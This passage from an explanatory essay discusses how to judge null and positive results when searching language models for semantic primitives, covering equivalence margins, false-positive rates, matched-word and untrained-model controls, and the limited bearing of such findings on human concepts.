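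For primes, the margin might be an advantage of 5 percentage points over matched words in accuracy on unseen vocabulary. Intervals of −1 to 3 points and −4 to 9 points would both be statistically nonsignificant, but only the first would let the researcher rule out an advantage that large. She would learn very little from the second. The models with planted primitives can help her choose the margin, because they show how large an advantage to expect when the primitives are present. A margin smaller than the score's random variation would be useless, and measurements like Chanin's help estimate that variation.

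### If the search succeeds

A positive result deserves the same suspicion. In the earlier example, the method has a sensitivity of 80% but also succeeds in 30% of models without primitives, so a success raises the probability that a model has primitives only from 50% to 73%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 5% would help more than any gain in sensitivity. Even if the method then found primitives in only 40% of the models that have them, a success would raise the probability to 89%.

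The main controls against false positives, including for claims like those of the 2026 study of primes and emotions, are matched words and an untrained copy of the model. A positive result can also come from the researcher's choices, so someone else should repeat it with a model and words that the researcher didn't use to design the method.

Even a convincing success would mainly be a discovery about the model. Under the earlier assumption of a 30% chance that networks and people match, the result that raised belief in the model's primitives to 73% would raise belief in human primitives to only about 57%. The model learned from human-written text, so it might have picked up WANT as a useful summary of how English speakers use hundreds of verbs, even if WANT is not part of those speakers' own concepts.
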